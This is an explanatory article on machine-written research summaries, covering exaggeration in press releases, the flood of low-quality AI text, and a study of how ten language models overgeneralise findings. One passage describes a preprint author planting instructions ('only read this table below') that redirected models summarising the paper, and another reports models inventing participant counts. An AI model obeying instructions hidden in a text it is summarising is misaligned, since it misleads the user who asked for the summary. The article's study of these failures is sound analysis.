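# Machine-written research summaries and the risk of low-quality text flooding scientific communication

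## How research reaches its readers and where machine-written text enters

Scientists report their results in papers, which journals usually send to other specialists for peer review before publishing. Many scientists also post a preprint, a version anyone can read before that review. Most people who hear about a result never open either version and instead read something shorter: the abstract, a publisher's digest, a plain-language summary for non-specialists, a press release, a news story, a social media post or, in the last few years, a chatbot's answer.

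People wrote nearly all of these texts until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes and rewrites text on request. It can turn a paper into any of the shorter forms in about a minute. Text is machine-written if a language model produced it from a paper or a prompt and no person rewrote it. It is machine-edited if a person wrote it and a language model then revised it. Summaries produced this quickly could help readers find and understand good research, but they could also make it harder to find among text that is inaccurate, overblown or not worth the time. The effect depends largely on fidelity, which is how accurately and completely a summary reports its paper, and on how much other text competes for the same reader.

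### From the abstract to the chatbot

A preprint about ChatGPT followed most of this route in June 2025. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) studied 54 people writing essays with a language model, a search engine or no tool. The researchers recorded the participants' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp.

Authors write the first summary of a paper, its abstract. For a journal article, peer reviewers and an editor read the abstract before publication. Researchers post preprints without that check because peer review can take many months. Authors now also use language models to help with the writing. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tools for every stage of research, describes writing assistants that do anything from correcting grammar to drafting a whole paper.

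Some publishers add their own digests, which editors or staff writers traditionally wrote and checked. Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, now sells authors a machine-written version. The $49 "Media Kit" contains a research brief of about 300 words for fellow scientists, a plain-language summary of about 250 words, an audio summary and ready-made social media posts, according to the journalist Harrison Dupré's article for the news site Futurism, *The Publisher of the Journal "Nature" Is Emailing Authors of Scientific Papers*. Springer Nature warns buyers that "even the best AI tools make mistakes" and asks them to review everything before using it. Simon Hammann, a food chemist who received the offer, pointed out that the research brief is essentially the abstract that authors write anyway.

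Researchers or their university's communications staff used to write plain-language summaries. At Yale School of Medicine, a language model now drafts them from the PDF of the paper. Each is about 400 words long and covers the question, why it matters, the methods, the findings, the implications and the next steps. One of the paper's authors must review the draft before it goes online, and the school excludes preprints. Its communications office treats these summaries as the default first level of coverage, including for papers that will never get a full news article and might otherwise have no summary. Machine-written summaries can also be easier to read than scientists' own. *Can AI help people trust scientists?*, an essay published by the biochemistry society ASBMB, reports its author's finding that the language model GPT-4 used more common words than researchers did in their summaries,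 such as "job" in place of "occupation".

Press officers have long drafted press releases in dialogue with the scientists, who normally approve the text before it goes to journalists. Press offices have quickly adopted language models for this step, at least in Germany. In Justus Henke and Matthias Begenat's survey of the heads of university press offices there, the share using text-generation tools rose from 22% in 2023 to 84% in 2025, according to CAIS's *AI Use in Science Communications Is Established, but Hardly Strategic* (2026). Fifty-five percent said they regularly used AI specifically to produce text, and 69% thought their staff probably used AI more than the department officially acknowledged, so even the managers may not know which releases a model drafted.

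Company press releases show a similar rise. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated from word patterns that language models had written or substantially modified about 24% of the text on one distribution service, Newswire, by September 2024. On two other services, the share in the science and technology category reached just under 17% by the end of 2023. These are mostly commercial announcements. The method also attributed 2–3% of text from before ChatGPT's release to language models, which gives a sense of its error.

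Many research press releases reach journalists through EurekAlert!, a distribution site run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). EurekAlert!'s *Content Eligibility Guidelines*, last updated in May 2024, exclude AI-generated text and releases about preprints. But the staff do not review the science, and the organisation that submits a release is solely responsible for its accuracy. The rule against AI text therefore depends heavily on contributors' honesty.

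AAAS also publishes the journal *Science*, whose press team still writes its briefs for reporters by hand. The team sends out about five a week, each 250 to 350 words long, its senior writer Abigail Eisenstadt said on the podcast Grammar Girl. From December 2023 the team spent a year testing whether the paid version of ChatGPT could do the job. Writers rated ChatGPT's summaries of papers they had already covered, and Eisenstadt (2025) concluded that the summaries did not meet the team's standards. The test was not neutral, because the writers knew which text was ChatGPT's and were comparing it with their own work, and the models of 2023 are now well out of date. But the writers had read the papers, so they could notice what the summaries left out.

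Next, a journalist writes a news story and an editor checks it. The ChatGPT preprint received a lot of coverage. In *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills*, Chow (2025) wrote in *TIME* that the study had returned "some concerning results", but noted the small sample and the lack of peer review. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* put scientists' warnings against over-reading the experiment directly under the headline. *TIME* corrected its story six days after publication because it had mischaracterised how the preprint described the version of ChatGPT, a description in which the researchers had themselves made a typo.

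Language models now write some news stories. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 through a detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. The detector flagged about 9% as wholly or partly machine-written, with higher rates in science and technology (16.1%) and health (11.7%). The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector. An outside evaluation found that it wrongly flags 0.08% of human-written texts, which is far too low to explain a result of 9%. For the partly machine-written articles, the label doesn't show whether the model drafted the story or tidied a paragraph.

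On social media, authors, press offices and interested readers write posts to draw attention to a paper, and usually nobody reviews them. Chow reported that several users ran the ChatGPT preprint through language models and posted the resulting summaries. Nataliya Kosmyna, the preprint's lead author, had expected this and had planted instructions in the paper, one of which told language models to "only read this table below", so that their summaries would miss most of the content. In their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (2025), Kosmyna and Hauptmann complained that many people, including journalists, had summarised the paper this way, and that this "adds to the noise". They also asked reporters to avoid words such as "dumb", "brain rot" and "harm". But some of the alarm came from Kosmyna herself, who had told *TIME* that introducing ChatGPT in kindergartens would be "absolutely bad and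 detrimental".

A reader may also skip all of these texts and ask a chatbot. No person writes the answer, and no one checks it unless the reader does. In *Generative AI in SciComm* (2026), which Longtin posted on the PLOS SciComm blog, the doctoral student Apeksha Srivastava describes asking ChatGPT to explain black holes in simple words. ChatGPT compared a black hole to a very powerful vacuum cleaner, and Srivastava's 12-year-old cousin, who might have given up on NASA's definition, was fascinated. The comparison is somewhat wrong, because from a distance a black hole pulls no harder than a star of the same mass. The boy gained an interest in the subject and a rough idea of it, but also a misconception he had no way to notice.

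### How a language model writes a summary

A language model receives the paper's text with an instruction, such as a request to summarise it for general readers, and writes the summary one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely every piece in its vocabulary is to come next, selects a likely one and adds it to the text. It learns to calculate these probabilities in training. Developers first have it predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, then adjust it towards answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. The probabilities also depend on the paper being summarised, so summaries generally stay on topic and are often right. But the basic process has no separate step that compares the finished sentence with the paper's methods and results. Developers can add such a step, and some models reread and revise their drafts,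 but they generate the revisions in the same way.

Fluency is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. One of the studies in the *Science* test had found a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia, but the correlation went away in adulthood. ChatGPT offered the fluent but false headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". In an interview for The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*, Eisenstadt said that an editor would have to read the whole study to catch the mistake. Kosmyna's planted instructions exploited a different weakness. A model receives the user's request and the paper as one continuous text, so it can treat a sentence in the paper as an instruction.

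In the same test, ChatGPT handled review articles and commentaries well. Eisenstadt said this was because a person had already done the interpreting in those texts, and the program only had to condense it.

### Exaggeration before language models

Human writers also turn correlations into causes. The best-known evidence comes from Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, published in the medical journal BMJ. They collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. They counted a text as exaggerated if it gave readers more direct advice than the paper did, made a stronger causal claim from correlational data, or applied a study of animals or cells to humans when the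 paper did not. On each measure, between a third and two fifths of the releases exaggerated. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015.

| Type of exaggeration | Share of releases, 2011 (Sumner and colleagues) | Share of releases, 2014–15 (Bratton and colleagues) | News exaggerated after an exaggerated / a faithful release, 2011 | The same, 2014–15 |
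|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 51% | 58% / 17% | 49% / 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 27% | 81% / 18% | 82% / 16% |
| Animals or cells to humans | 36% | 21% | 86% / 10% | 72% / 9% |

The results for causal claims and animal research held up well. The result for advice did not, probably because of how exaggeration was defined. If a press officer added a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate that wasn't in the paper, the coders had to record it as an exaggeration.

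This does not prove that the releases misled the journalists, because a reporter who read only the paper might have overstated it in the same way. Still, other research points to press releases as the main source of science news, and Sumner and colleagues placed most of the responsibility on the scientists who approve them. They also thought their figures understated the exaggeration, because they measured it against the papers, which exaggerate too. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* reviewed trials whose main result was not statistically significant and found spin, wording that makes a result look better than it is, in 33% of the abstracts. A language model that summarised such an abstract accurately would repeat the spin.

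Results from three studies are consistent with exaggerated press releases having a modest advantage in getting news coverage. Sumner and colleagues found no significant difference, but on all three measures exaggerated releases were about seven percentage points more likely to get at least one story, and the uncertainty allowed for a gain of 20 points or more. Bratton and colleagues also found no significant difference, but they cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

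More careful wording in press releases does not seem to reduce news coverage. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. For some releases, the researchers suggested more careful causal wording; for others, an explicit statement of what the study design could show; for a third group, both; and for the rest, only an irrelevant word change. Coverage was 55% both for releases whose claims the researchers had intended to correct and for the others. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases in the first group and 52% in the second. The difference was small partly because most releases in the comparison group already matched their claims to the evidence.

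Press offices may have improved after the criticism. Bratton, Adams and colleagues found in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020) that the share of releases presenting a correlation as a cause fell from 28% in early 2014 to 13% in early 2015, just after the BMJ study came out. They caution that the drop could be due to chance or other changes. They also estimated that 40% of the correlational papers in their sample themselves contained causal claims.

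The habit persists. Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, compared 61 releases about a brain disease linked to repeated head impacts with the abstracts of the underlying papers. They gave each causal word zero, one or two points and averaged the points for each text. In 39 of the 61 pairs, the release scored higher than the abstract. This measure is crude, since "effect" earns two points even in the phrase "no effect", and the release with the widest gap contained only one causal word. The careful hand-coding of the earlier studies deserves more weight. The standard that machine-written press text has to meet is the actual record of human press offices, as documented in these studies, rather than an ideal summary.

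### Signal and noise

The problem involves volume as well as accuracy. Engineers use the signal-to-noise ratio to compare the strength of a wanted signal with background interference. In research communication, it can mean the number of items worth a reader's time compared with the number that are not.

Suppose that 100 items appear in a field each month, and 20 of them are worth reading. A reader who opens ten at random will find two good ones on average. Now suppose that language models make writing easier and add 200 items a month, of which ten are worth reading. The field then has 30 good items out of 300, so a reader who opens ten at random will find only one good item on average, even though more good material exists than before.

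Readers choose what to read by titles, abstracts, authors' names and recommendations, which together act as a filter. Suppose this filter lets through 80% of the good items and 20% of the bad. Before the increase, it passes 16 good and 16 bad items, so half of what the reader sees is worth reading. After the increase, the same filter passes 24 good and 54 bad items, and the share worth reading falls to about 31%.

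The filter might well become less effective, though. Clumsy or careless writing used to be a clue, if an unfair one, that the work behind it was careless too. If language models make every item equally polished, that clue loses its value. If the filter then passes half of the bad items, the reader gets 24 good items and 135 bad ones, and the good share falls to about 15%.

Summaries can also help the reader. If they let the person who opened ten items at random check 30 in the same time, that reader finds three good ones in the enlarged pile, compared with two before the new text appeared. The reader breaks even at 20 items, twice the old speed, provided the summaries are accurate enough to show which papers are good. A reader who checks 30 but wrongly discards one good paper in three because of a poor summary finds only two, as before.

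## Three views of what machine-written summaries will do to research communication

Whether machine-written summaries help or hurt readers depends on how many items language models add, how good the items are and how well people can still sort them. Some editors and scientists expect easily produced text to make good work hard to find. Publishers and some science communicators expect the summaries to open research to people who could not read it before. Other scientists think that the way universities and funders reward researchers causes the glut of low-quality work, and that language models only make it worse. Many people hold parts of more than one of these views.

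Much of the argument concerns machine-written papers and may need changes before it applies to machine-written summaries. A new paper competes with other papers for reviewers and readers. A summary on a paper's own web page competes with little except the abstract, while a post about the same paper competes with everything else in a feed.

### Cheap text will drown good work

Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, wrote in an editorial of 16 July 2026, *AI in scientific publishing*, that "rigorous human checking of AI-generated research papers is creating bottlenecks" and that publishers need more human effort as a result. The editorial's subtitle, "Slower, worse, and more expensive", reverses a management saying, popularised by a NASA administrator in the 1990s, that new technology should make products faster, better and cheaper.

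Zhao Bin of Fudan University in Shanghai translated the editorial into Chinese and attached the translation to a rebuttal, *批驳Science主编最近对AI认识的10个角度* (2026) ("Ten angles for refuting the *Science* editor's recent views on AI"). In the translation, Thorp argues that language models speed up both research and writing, so *Science* and other journals receive more submissions, and that more of those submissions contain errors the models introduced, including references to papers that don't exist. He adds that software can find some of the errors, but a person still has to interpret each automated report, write to the authors and decide whether to publish, so checking papers hasn't become easier the way writing them has.

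Thorp had given the historical version of the argument earlier in the year in a newsletter post, *Hating and loving AI in 2026*. The post lists technologies that Thorp had helped introduce during 30 years in university management and publishing, such as online class registration and electronic health records. The salespeople always promised more output for less money. Thorp found them "half-right" because the institution could do more, but it spent heavily and needed extra staff to run the new system. Thorp also complained that "bad summaries and AI overviews lead people in the wrong direction", and predicted that AI would turn the existing literature into "secondary mush" while adding "primary mush".

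Thorp does not oppose the technology itself. *Science* uses software to catch altered images and to check that authors have posted their data, and Thorp thinks these tools improve papers. Phelan (2026), in *First Editorial of 2026*, summarised Thorp's position in January as a belief that AI will let scientists do more if they choose the right uses. Thorp complains that none of the technology has saved money.

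The research ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini are more worried about dishonesty. In *The Vicious Spiral of AI Slop* (American Scientist, 2026), they warn of a flood of text, figures and citations that are partly or wholly false and very hard to detect. ("Slop" is the usual word for low-quality machine-made content.) They think AI turns cheating from individual misdeeds into "a thriving industrial pipeline".

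*In the age of AI, we must double down on the skills*, by the science writer Nicole Sharp (2026), describes how the flood of low-quality text gives careful readers more to check. Scientists used to be able to trace an idea to a paper by real people, who would suffer if they had committed fraud. Now, Sharp writes, a reader may have to ask whether the authors, their institutions or the experiments ever existed. Sharp's main example is a 2024 hoax in which a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented a disease, "bixonimania", and publicised it in blog posts and two preprints. The preprints thanked a colleague at Starfleet Academy and included the statement "this entire paper is made up". Chatbots spread word of the disease anyway, and a peer-reviewed article cited one of the preprints. The article was later retracted over its authors' objections.

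One hoax cannot show how often this happens, and people could plant fake papers long before language models. But it supports Sharp's practical point that bad text also harms people who never use a language model. An author who copies a reference from a trusted paper without looking it up may now be citing something that doesn't exist. Sharp advises checking everything, and she accepts that this will slow everyone down.

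Editors could once skip some of this checking because well-written papers were more likely to be good. Mathijs de Vaan, who studied the effect of language models on scientific publishing using preprints, said in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that evaluators now face more articles, and weaker ones that "look really good on the outside". If good writing is no longer a sign of quality, editors have to read further into each paper before rejecting it.

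A few writers also describe a feedback loop. In a letter in *AI Slop Risks Future Discovery*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the chair of an advisory committee at the preprint-review group PREreview warns that developers will train future models on today's machine-written papers, making those models worse. Researchers call this effect model collapse. This is the weakest part of the case because it assumes developers will train on whatever they find without filtering it, and they have a strong commercial reason to filter.

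The central claim about checking is much stronger, although Thorp offers little evidence for it. Zhao fairly objects that the editorial gives no figures on rejections, false alarms or fraudulent papers that got through. Thorp does know what *Science* pays for its tools and staff, because he had to ask for the money. But one selective journal's costs are weak evidence of the balance of costs and benefits for science as a whole, which would have to include the time researchers save.

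Another journal editor has given figures. James Evans, a sociologist and data scientist at the University of Chicago who edits two journals, said in August 2026 that submissions had risen about ninefold and that more than 90% were machine-made slop, according to Li (2026), in *科学家使用大型语言模型将“做得更多，质量更差”* ("Scientists using large language models will 'do more, less well'"). At those rates, a journal that used to receive 100 papers a year would now receive 900, and fewer than 90 of them would not be slop. Its editor would have to sort through nine times as many papers to find no more good ones than before. These figures are one editor's impression of two journals, which may be unusual, but they fit the pattern that Thorp fears.

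Thorp and Zhao also disagree about whether better models will solve the problem. Thorp cites an argument that errors will persist for as long as researchers use language models, because the models connect words by probability and do not reason toward the truth. Zhao replies that people make errors too, that brains also work by probabilistic connections, and that current models can use tools and check their own work in ways that the models of 2023 could not. Zhao's argument is stronger, since an error rate can be tolerable without reaching zero. But a falling error rate would not necessarily help Thorp. Suppose that a journal receives 100 submissions and ten contain an invented reference. If better models halve that rate while submissions triple, 15 of 300 will contain one. A reader who picks a paper at random is half as likely to get a bad one, but the journal's staff have to find 15 bad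 papers instead of ten and search three times as many submissions.

A flood of machine-written text slows journals down because journals check what they publish. Usually nobody checks a summary in a social media post or a chatbot's answer, so the harm there is errors that reach the reader rather than delay.

### Machine summaries widen access

The case for machine-written summaries starts with how hard human-written ones are to read. The journal *PNAS* publishes two summaries of each paper, an abstract for scientists and a "significance statement" for a wider audience. In *From complexity to clarity*, Markowitz (2024) found that the statements were only slightly simpler than the abstracts. When GPT-4 wrote statements from the same abstracts, the difference more than doubled.

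In his essay for ASBMB, Markowitz suggests that jargon may be one reason trust in science has declined, and that simpler machine-written summaries could help restore it. He bases this hope partly on experiments with readers. He also warns that simplifying a text can remove nuance, and that errors can slip through if nobody is paying attention. He concedes that scientists could get the same benefits by writing more plainly, "no AI necessary". But asking them to do so may not be enough, since the summaries that scientists wrote for a wider audience in *PNAS* were barely simpler than their abstracts.

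Apeksha Srivastava, the student whose young cousin enjoyed ChatGPT's account of black holes, makes a more modest case in the piece that Longtin posted. Srivastava writes that such tools "can both bridge and block effective science communication", so users need to know the pitfalls as well as the benefits.

Publishers tend to put more weight on the benefits. In its press release *Springer Nature embraces AI tools across the publishing process* (March 2026), the company said it was introducing machine-written research summaries, search in ordinary language and a chat function within papers "to further support research discovery, accessibility and engagement". It gave authors a more practical reason for using its Media Kit. In the email that Harrison Dupré obtained, it called writing for different audiences "tedious and time-intensive". The company also said that researchers need to reach colleagues,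 funders, policymakers and the public.

These are reasonable aims, but Springer Nature is selling the product. Accessibility can also conflict with engagement, because readers benefit from a summary clear enough to show that a paper is not relevant, while the publisher would rather they click through to it.

The best argument for access concerns scientists reading outside their own field. Michael Nelson sits on the board that oversees the digital library of the ACM, the main professional society for computing. In *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?*, Nelson (2026) tries to explain why many authors reacted angrily to machine-written summaries in the library. He argues that authors judge summaries of their own papers, which nobody knows better, so a summary can at most match the abstract, and any small mistake is glaring. But the same people often read papers from other fields and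 wonder why the authors can't write plainly.

Nelson tested a service on the preprint site bioRxiv that offers summaries at several reading levels, using a biology preprint. The original abstract had 219 words, the "expert" summary 107 and the "general" one 88. Nelson, who last studied biology or chemistry in high school about 40 years ago, found both summaries easier to follow than the abstract. He was tentative about whether they were any good: "I guess so", he wrote, "although I'm not sure what else to evaluate them against".

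That remark exposes the main weakness of the access argument. Nelson explains the difference between experts and outsiders with a lapse of judgement that the novelist Michael Crichton called Gell-Mann amnesia, in which a reader notices a newspaper's mistakes on a familiar subject but trusts it on everything else. If experts regularly find mistakes in summaries of their own work, outsiders have reason to expect similar mistakes in the summaries they find helpful. Their satisfaction shows that the summaries are readable, which is a real benefit, but it is very weak evidence that they are accurate.

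How accurate a summary needs to be depends on what the reader will use it for. A rough summary is enough for a computer scientist deciding whether to read a biology paper, but not for a patient deciding whether to stop taking a drug. Nelson expects texts for high school students to contain simplifications, "if not outright errors", and thinks language models are well suited to writing them because researchers have no practice at it. He recommends producing several summaries for different audiences, which authors could correct, and dropping those that only compete with the abstract.

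Access also matters to authors. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) analysed data from three large preprint repositories and concluded that language models reduce barriers for researchers who are not native speakers of English. This benefit comes mostly from help with editing or drafting papers, rather than from summaries. They also found that the complexity of a paper's language was becoming an unreliable sign of merit. People who welcome wider access can cite the first finding, and people who fear a flood of low-quality text can cite the second. Both findings describe the loss of clumsy writing as an unfair clue to a paper's merit.

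Some people see benefits but expect the harms to outweigh them. Kanta Dihal, who studies the public understanding of AI at Imperial College London, told Physics World in 2025 that AI could reduce inequalities, for example by giving people with disabilities accessible versions of course material. But she found its effects on science communication "in many ways more concerning than exciting", because of misuse and misinformation on a large scale.

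The access argument is strongest where the reader would otherwise have nothing to read. Yale's summaries cover some papers that no one would have written about, and one of the authors checks each summary. The argument is weaker where a machine-written text replaces a competent human one, or where difficult language isn't the obstacle. Many people don't read about research because they lack time or interest, and a simpler summary will not change that.

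### Incentives cause the noise

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, thinks the main problem is that universities reward scientists for publishing a lot, which language models help them do. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, presents a mathematical model in which even error-free tools lead scientists "to do more, less well". According to Li, Bergstrom told reporters that summer that the tools mostly reflect a fault science already had. He wants to judge tenure applicants on their five best papers, however many they have published, which would remove the reason to churn papers out.

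The astrophysicist Hiranya Peiris extends this argument in *Large language models are not the problem* (2026). Peiris writes that "the paper mill is not an AI invention; it is a human one", referring to the companies that sell fake papers to researchers. Peiris, who regularly uses Anthropic's model Claude to look for gaps in an argument, calls worries about a flood "not unfounded" but incomplete. Astronomers were already publishing thin and poorly checked papers because the profession counts papers and citations. Peiris thinks the hardest part of research is choosing important problems and learning which papers not to write. Language models may make the existing problems worse, but Peiris calls this "a risk of degree, not of kind". The one exception is systems that design, carry out and write up whole projects with hardly any human oversight, which Peiris says would be a serious new danger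 because nobody might understand how they had reached their conclusions.

There is good evidence that the trouble is old. Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, cites an estimate that scientific output has grown by about 4.1% a year in the modern era, doubling roughly every 17 years. He also describes habits that come from rewarding volume, such as slicing one study into several papers, and cites a large psychology project that reproduced only 36 of 97 published results. That project reported in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Sumner and colleagues likewise found that British press officers exaggerated findings in press releases from 2011, without any help from a machine.

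Zhao's reply to Thorp is the angriest statement of this view. Zhao accepts that invented references and heavier checking are real problems, but blames "publish or perish", the rule that researchers who don't publish lose their careers. He writes that many papers are meant for the institutions that count them, not for readers. A master's student may have to write a paper in the first year and publish it in the second, long before learning how. For that student, he argues, using a language model is a question of survival rather than ethics. Zhao compares early AI with the early internet, which also brought spam and confusion before it improved. He expects software to take over routine screening while people judge originality and ethics.

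Zhao also accuses Thorp of defending the interests of elite journals, which were slow and expensive long before AI. This may explain why an editor would notice rising costs first, but it doesn't show that the costs are imaginary. Zhao also faults Thorp for offering no data, yet asserts without providing any himself that AI has made producing junk papers more than a hundred times as efficient.

A more serious difficulty is that Zhao himself writes that language models turned ghostwriting from an expensive and risky service into a free tool for everyone. If so, the tool matters a good deal. Pressure to publish explains why researchers want more papers, but the price of writing helps determine how many they can produce. When writing becomes much cheaper and the pressure stays the same, they produce more. Peiris's distinction between degree and kind has the same problem. In the earlier example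 of a field whose output triples, the reader gets a much worse selection even though nobody's motives have changed.

Many writers accept that incentives and the ease of producing text can both be causes. Resnik and Hosseini also say that the publish-or-perish culture helped create the conditions for paper mills. A scientist at the funder Schmidt Sciences combines the two explanations in a letter published in the forum of Issues in Science and Technology, arguing that when "the narrative becomes cheap while the evidence beneath it stays expensive", a count of papers measures how fast people can produce text. The scientist proposes giving researchers credit for data, software and replications that others use.

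The remaining dispute is mostly about the remedy. People who blame incentives want to change how institutions judge scientists, and many of them expect little from anything else. In The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system*, the science writer Tim Requarth points out that researchers now receive their first major independent grant at 45, and says that such problems "will not be solved by faster tools". But institutions change slowly. Duede and colleagues themselves expect researchers to change their habits before universities change their rules. Journals have to deal with the submissions that arrive in the meantime.

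Some economists doubt that much needs fixing. According to Li, Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto told reporters that scientists can still choose to refine their work, and that less polishing may be an acceptable trade-off for more research. That could be true if the unpolished papers are sound and readers can find them.

Reforming tenure would also do little about many machine-written summaries. A publisher sells a promotional package to earn money, and a user posts a summary of someone else's preprint to get attention, so neither depends on a tenure committee. To cover these summaries, the argument has to include other rewards, especially the likes, shares and clicks that platforms count.

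### The facts in dispute

Several of these disagreements depend on facts that researchers can measure, the most basic being how accurate the summaries are. The access argument fails if machine-written summaries often mislead readers who can't check them. As with press releases, the fair comparison is with what people actually write. The direction of the errors matters as well as their number, because scattered mistakes may partly cancel out over many summaries, while consistent overstatement would distort readers' picture of a whole field.

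A model that summarises a paper faithfully on request might still exaggerate when a press office asks for a post that people will share. People who blame incentives for exaggeration would expect this, since human writers did the same. If accurate posts attract as much attention as inflated ones, publishers can pursue both accessibility and engagement with little conflict.

A rise in the number of papers would do little to show which view is right, because output was growing long before 2022. Thorp's argument holds only if output grows faster than the old trend and either average quality falls or there are too few people to check the work. Bergstrom and Peiris could accept all of that and still blame the reward system. Their explanation would gain support if the increase were largest where institutions put the most weight on the number of papers.

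Editors could sort submissions more easily if software reliably identified machine-written text. Zhao thinks it can't, and notes that OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy. That evidence is old, and newer detectors may be much more accurate. But even a perfect detector would only establish how someone produced a text, so it would flag a sound paper by a researcher who needed help with English along with a worthless one.

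Readers' judgement matters most when no editor has checked the text. Nelson expects outsiders to value summaries that experts dislike. Whether these summaries help them depends on whether they notice errors and adjust their trust when they know a machine wrote the text, and on what they understand and do afterwards.

Finally, it is unclear whether countermeasures can keep pace. One publishing executive predicted "a constant arms race" in The Atlantic's *Science Is Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). Adam Day, whose company Clear Skies helps publishers catch fraud, told the magazine that he has an advantage over people who investigate financial crime, because scientific fraudsters publish the evidence. He concentrates on companies that sell papers in bulk more than on individuals who have ChatGPT write one or two. Springer Nature says that in 2025 its AI tools identified 25,000 papers with problems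 such as fake references and manipulated images. If Thorp is right that a person has to follow up every automated report, its staff had 25,000 cases to check that year.

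## Whether machine-written summaries say what the papers say

A machine-written summary can include a number that isn't in the paper, leave out an important finding, or state a result more broadly or confidently than the researchers did. A reader with the paper open can catch an invented number fairly quickly. Omissions and overstatements are harder to notice, because every sentence in the summary may look right on its own.

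Ovelman, Kugley and colleagues (2024), in *The use of a large language model to create plain language summaries*, checked for several of these errors. They gave Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, the executive summaries of ten reviews of healthcare evidence and had it write a summary of each review for patients. Three of the ten gave a total number of participants that did not appear in the source. The follow-up prompt asked for this number whenever the first draft lacked it, which may have encouraged the model to make one up. Only one summary covered every key finding. Another, about vaccine safety, reported results for "vaccines routinely given to children" without naming the vaccines, so a parent could not tell whether the results applied to a particular vaccine.

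Any summary has to leave things out. In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) argue that how much a summary omits matters less than whether readers can recover what is missing, and they want AI tools to report both. Authors have spotted mistakes in publishers' machine-written summaries of their papers, but most readers don't know a paper well enough to do that.

Unsupported claims may be a bigger problem than wrong figures, at least in summaries of clinical trials. For *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 output pairs on six measures, using a scale from one (clear violation) to three (fully faithful). The average score was 2.29 for factual accuracy but 1.55 for avoiding claims that the source did not support. A second annotator might have scored them differently.

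### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

The most detailed evidence on overstatement comes from Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models, 4,300 of them based on abstracts and 600 on full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The 100 full articles all reported clinical studies, and each had a matching digest in NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarise new research for clinicians.

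Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three features in how a text stated its results. The first was a generic claim, which describes a whole category but leaves unclear how many of its members it covers. For example, "Children like sweets" could mean some children, most or all. The second was the present tense, which implies that a result holds in general, whereas the past tense ties it to the people in the study. The third was advice, which researchers may have chosen not to give because their evidence was too weak to support it.

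| Change | In the abstract | In the machine-written summary |
|---|---|---|
| Specific finding to generic claim | Among patients who had a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin "resulted in a significantly higher rate" of blood clots within 90 days than the drug enoxaparin | "Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations (LLaMA 3.3) |
| Past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
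| Finding to advice | The results "have immediate implications for government communicators" | "Government communicators should consider" more formal designs (Claude 2) |

Two researchers coded a text as generalised if its results contained at least one of these features. Peters and Chin-Yee report that a third researcher, who did not know which texts were machine-written, coded 100 of them and largely agreed with the first two. The agreement scores were between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement.

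They also varied the prompt. In one version they only asked for a summary, in a second they told the model to "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", and in a third they told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The next table gives the number of generalised texts for the 100 medical abstracts, the only set that all ten models summarised. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

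| Text | Plain request | Step-by-step request | Accuracy request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 | 51 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

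The highest rate came from Meta's LLaMA 3.3 when the prompt asked for accuracy. Of the 100 abstracts, 20 were already generalised, compared with 93 of the model's summaries, so it had broadened 73 of the 80 that it could. With the same prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened eight.

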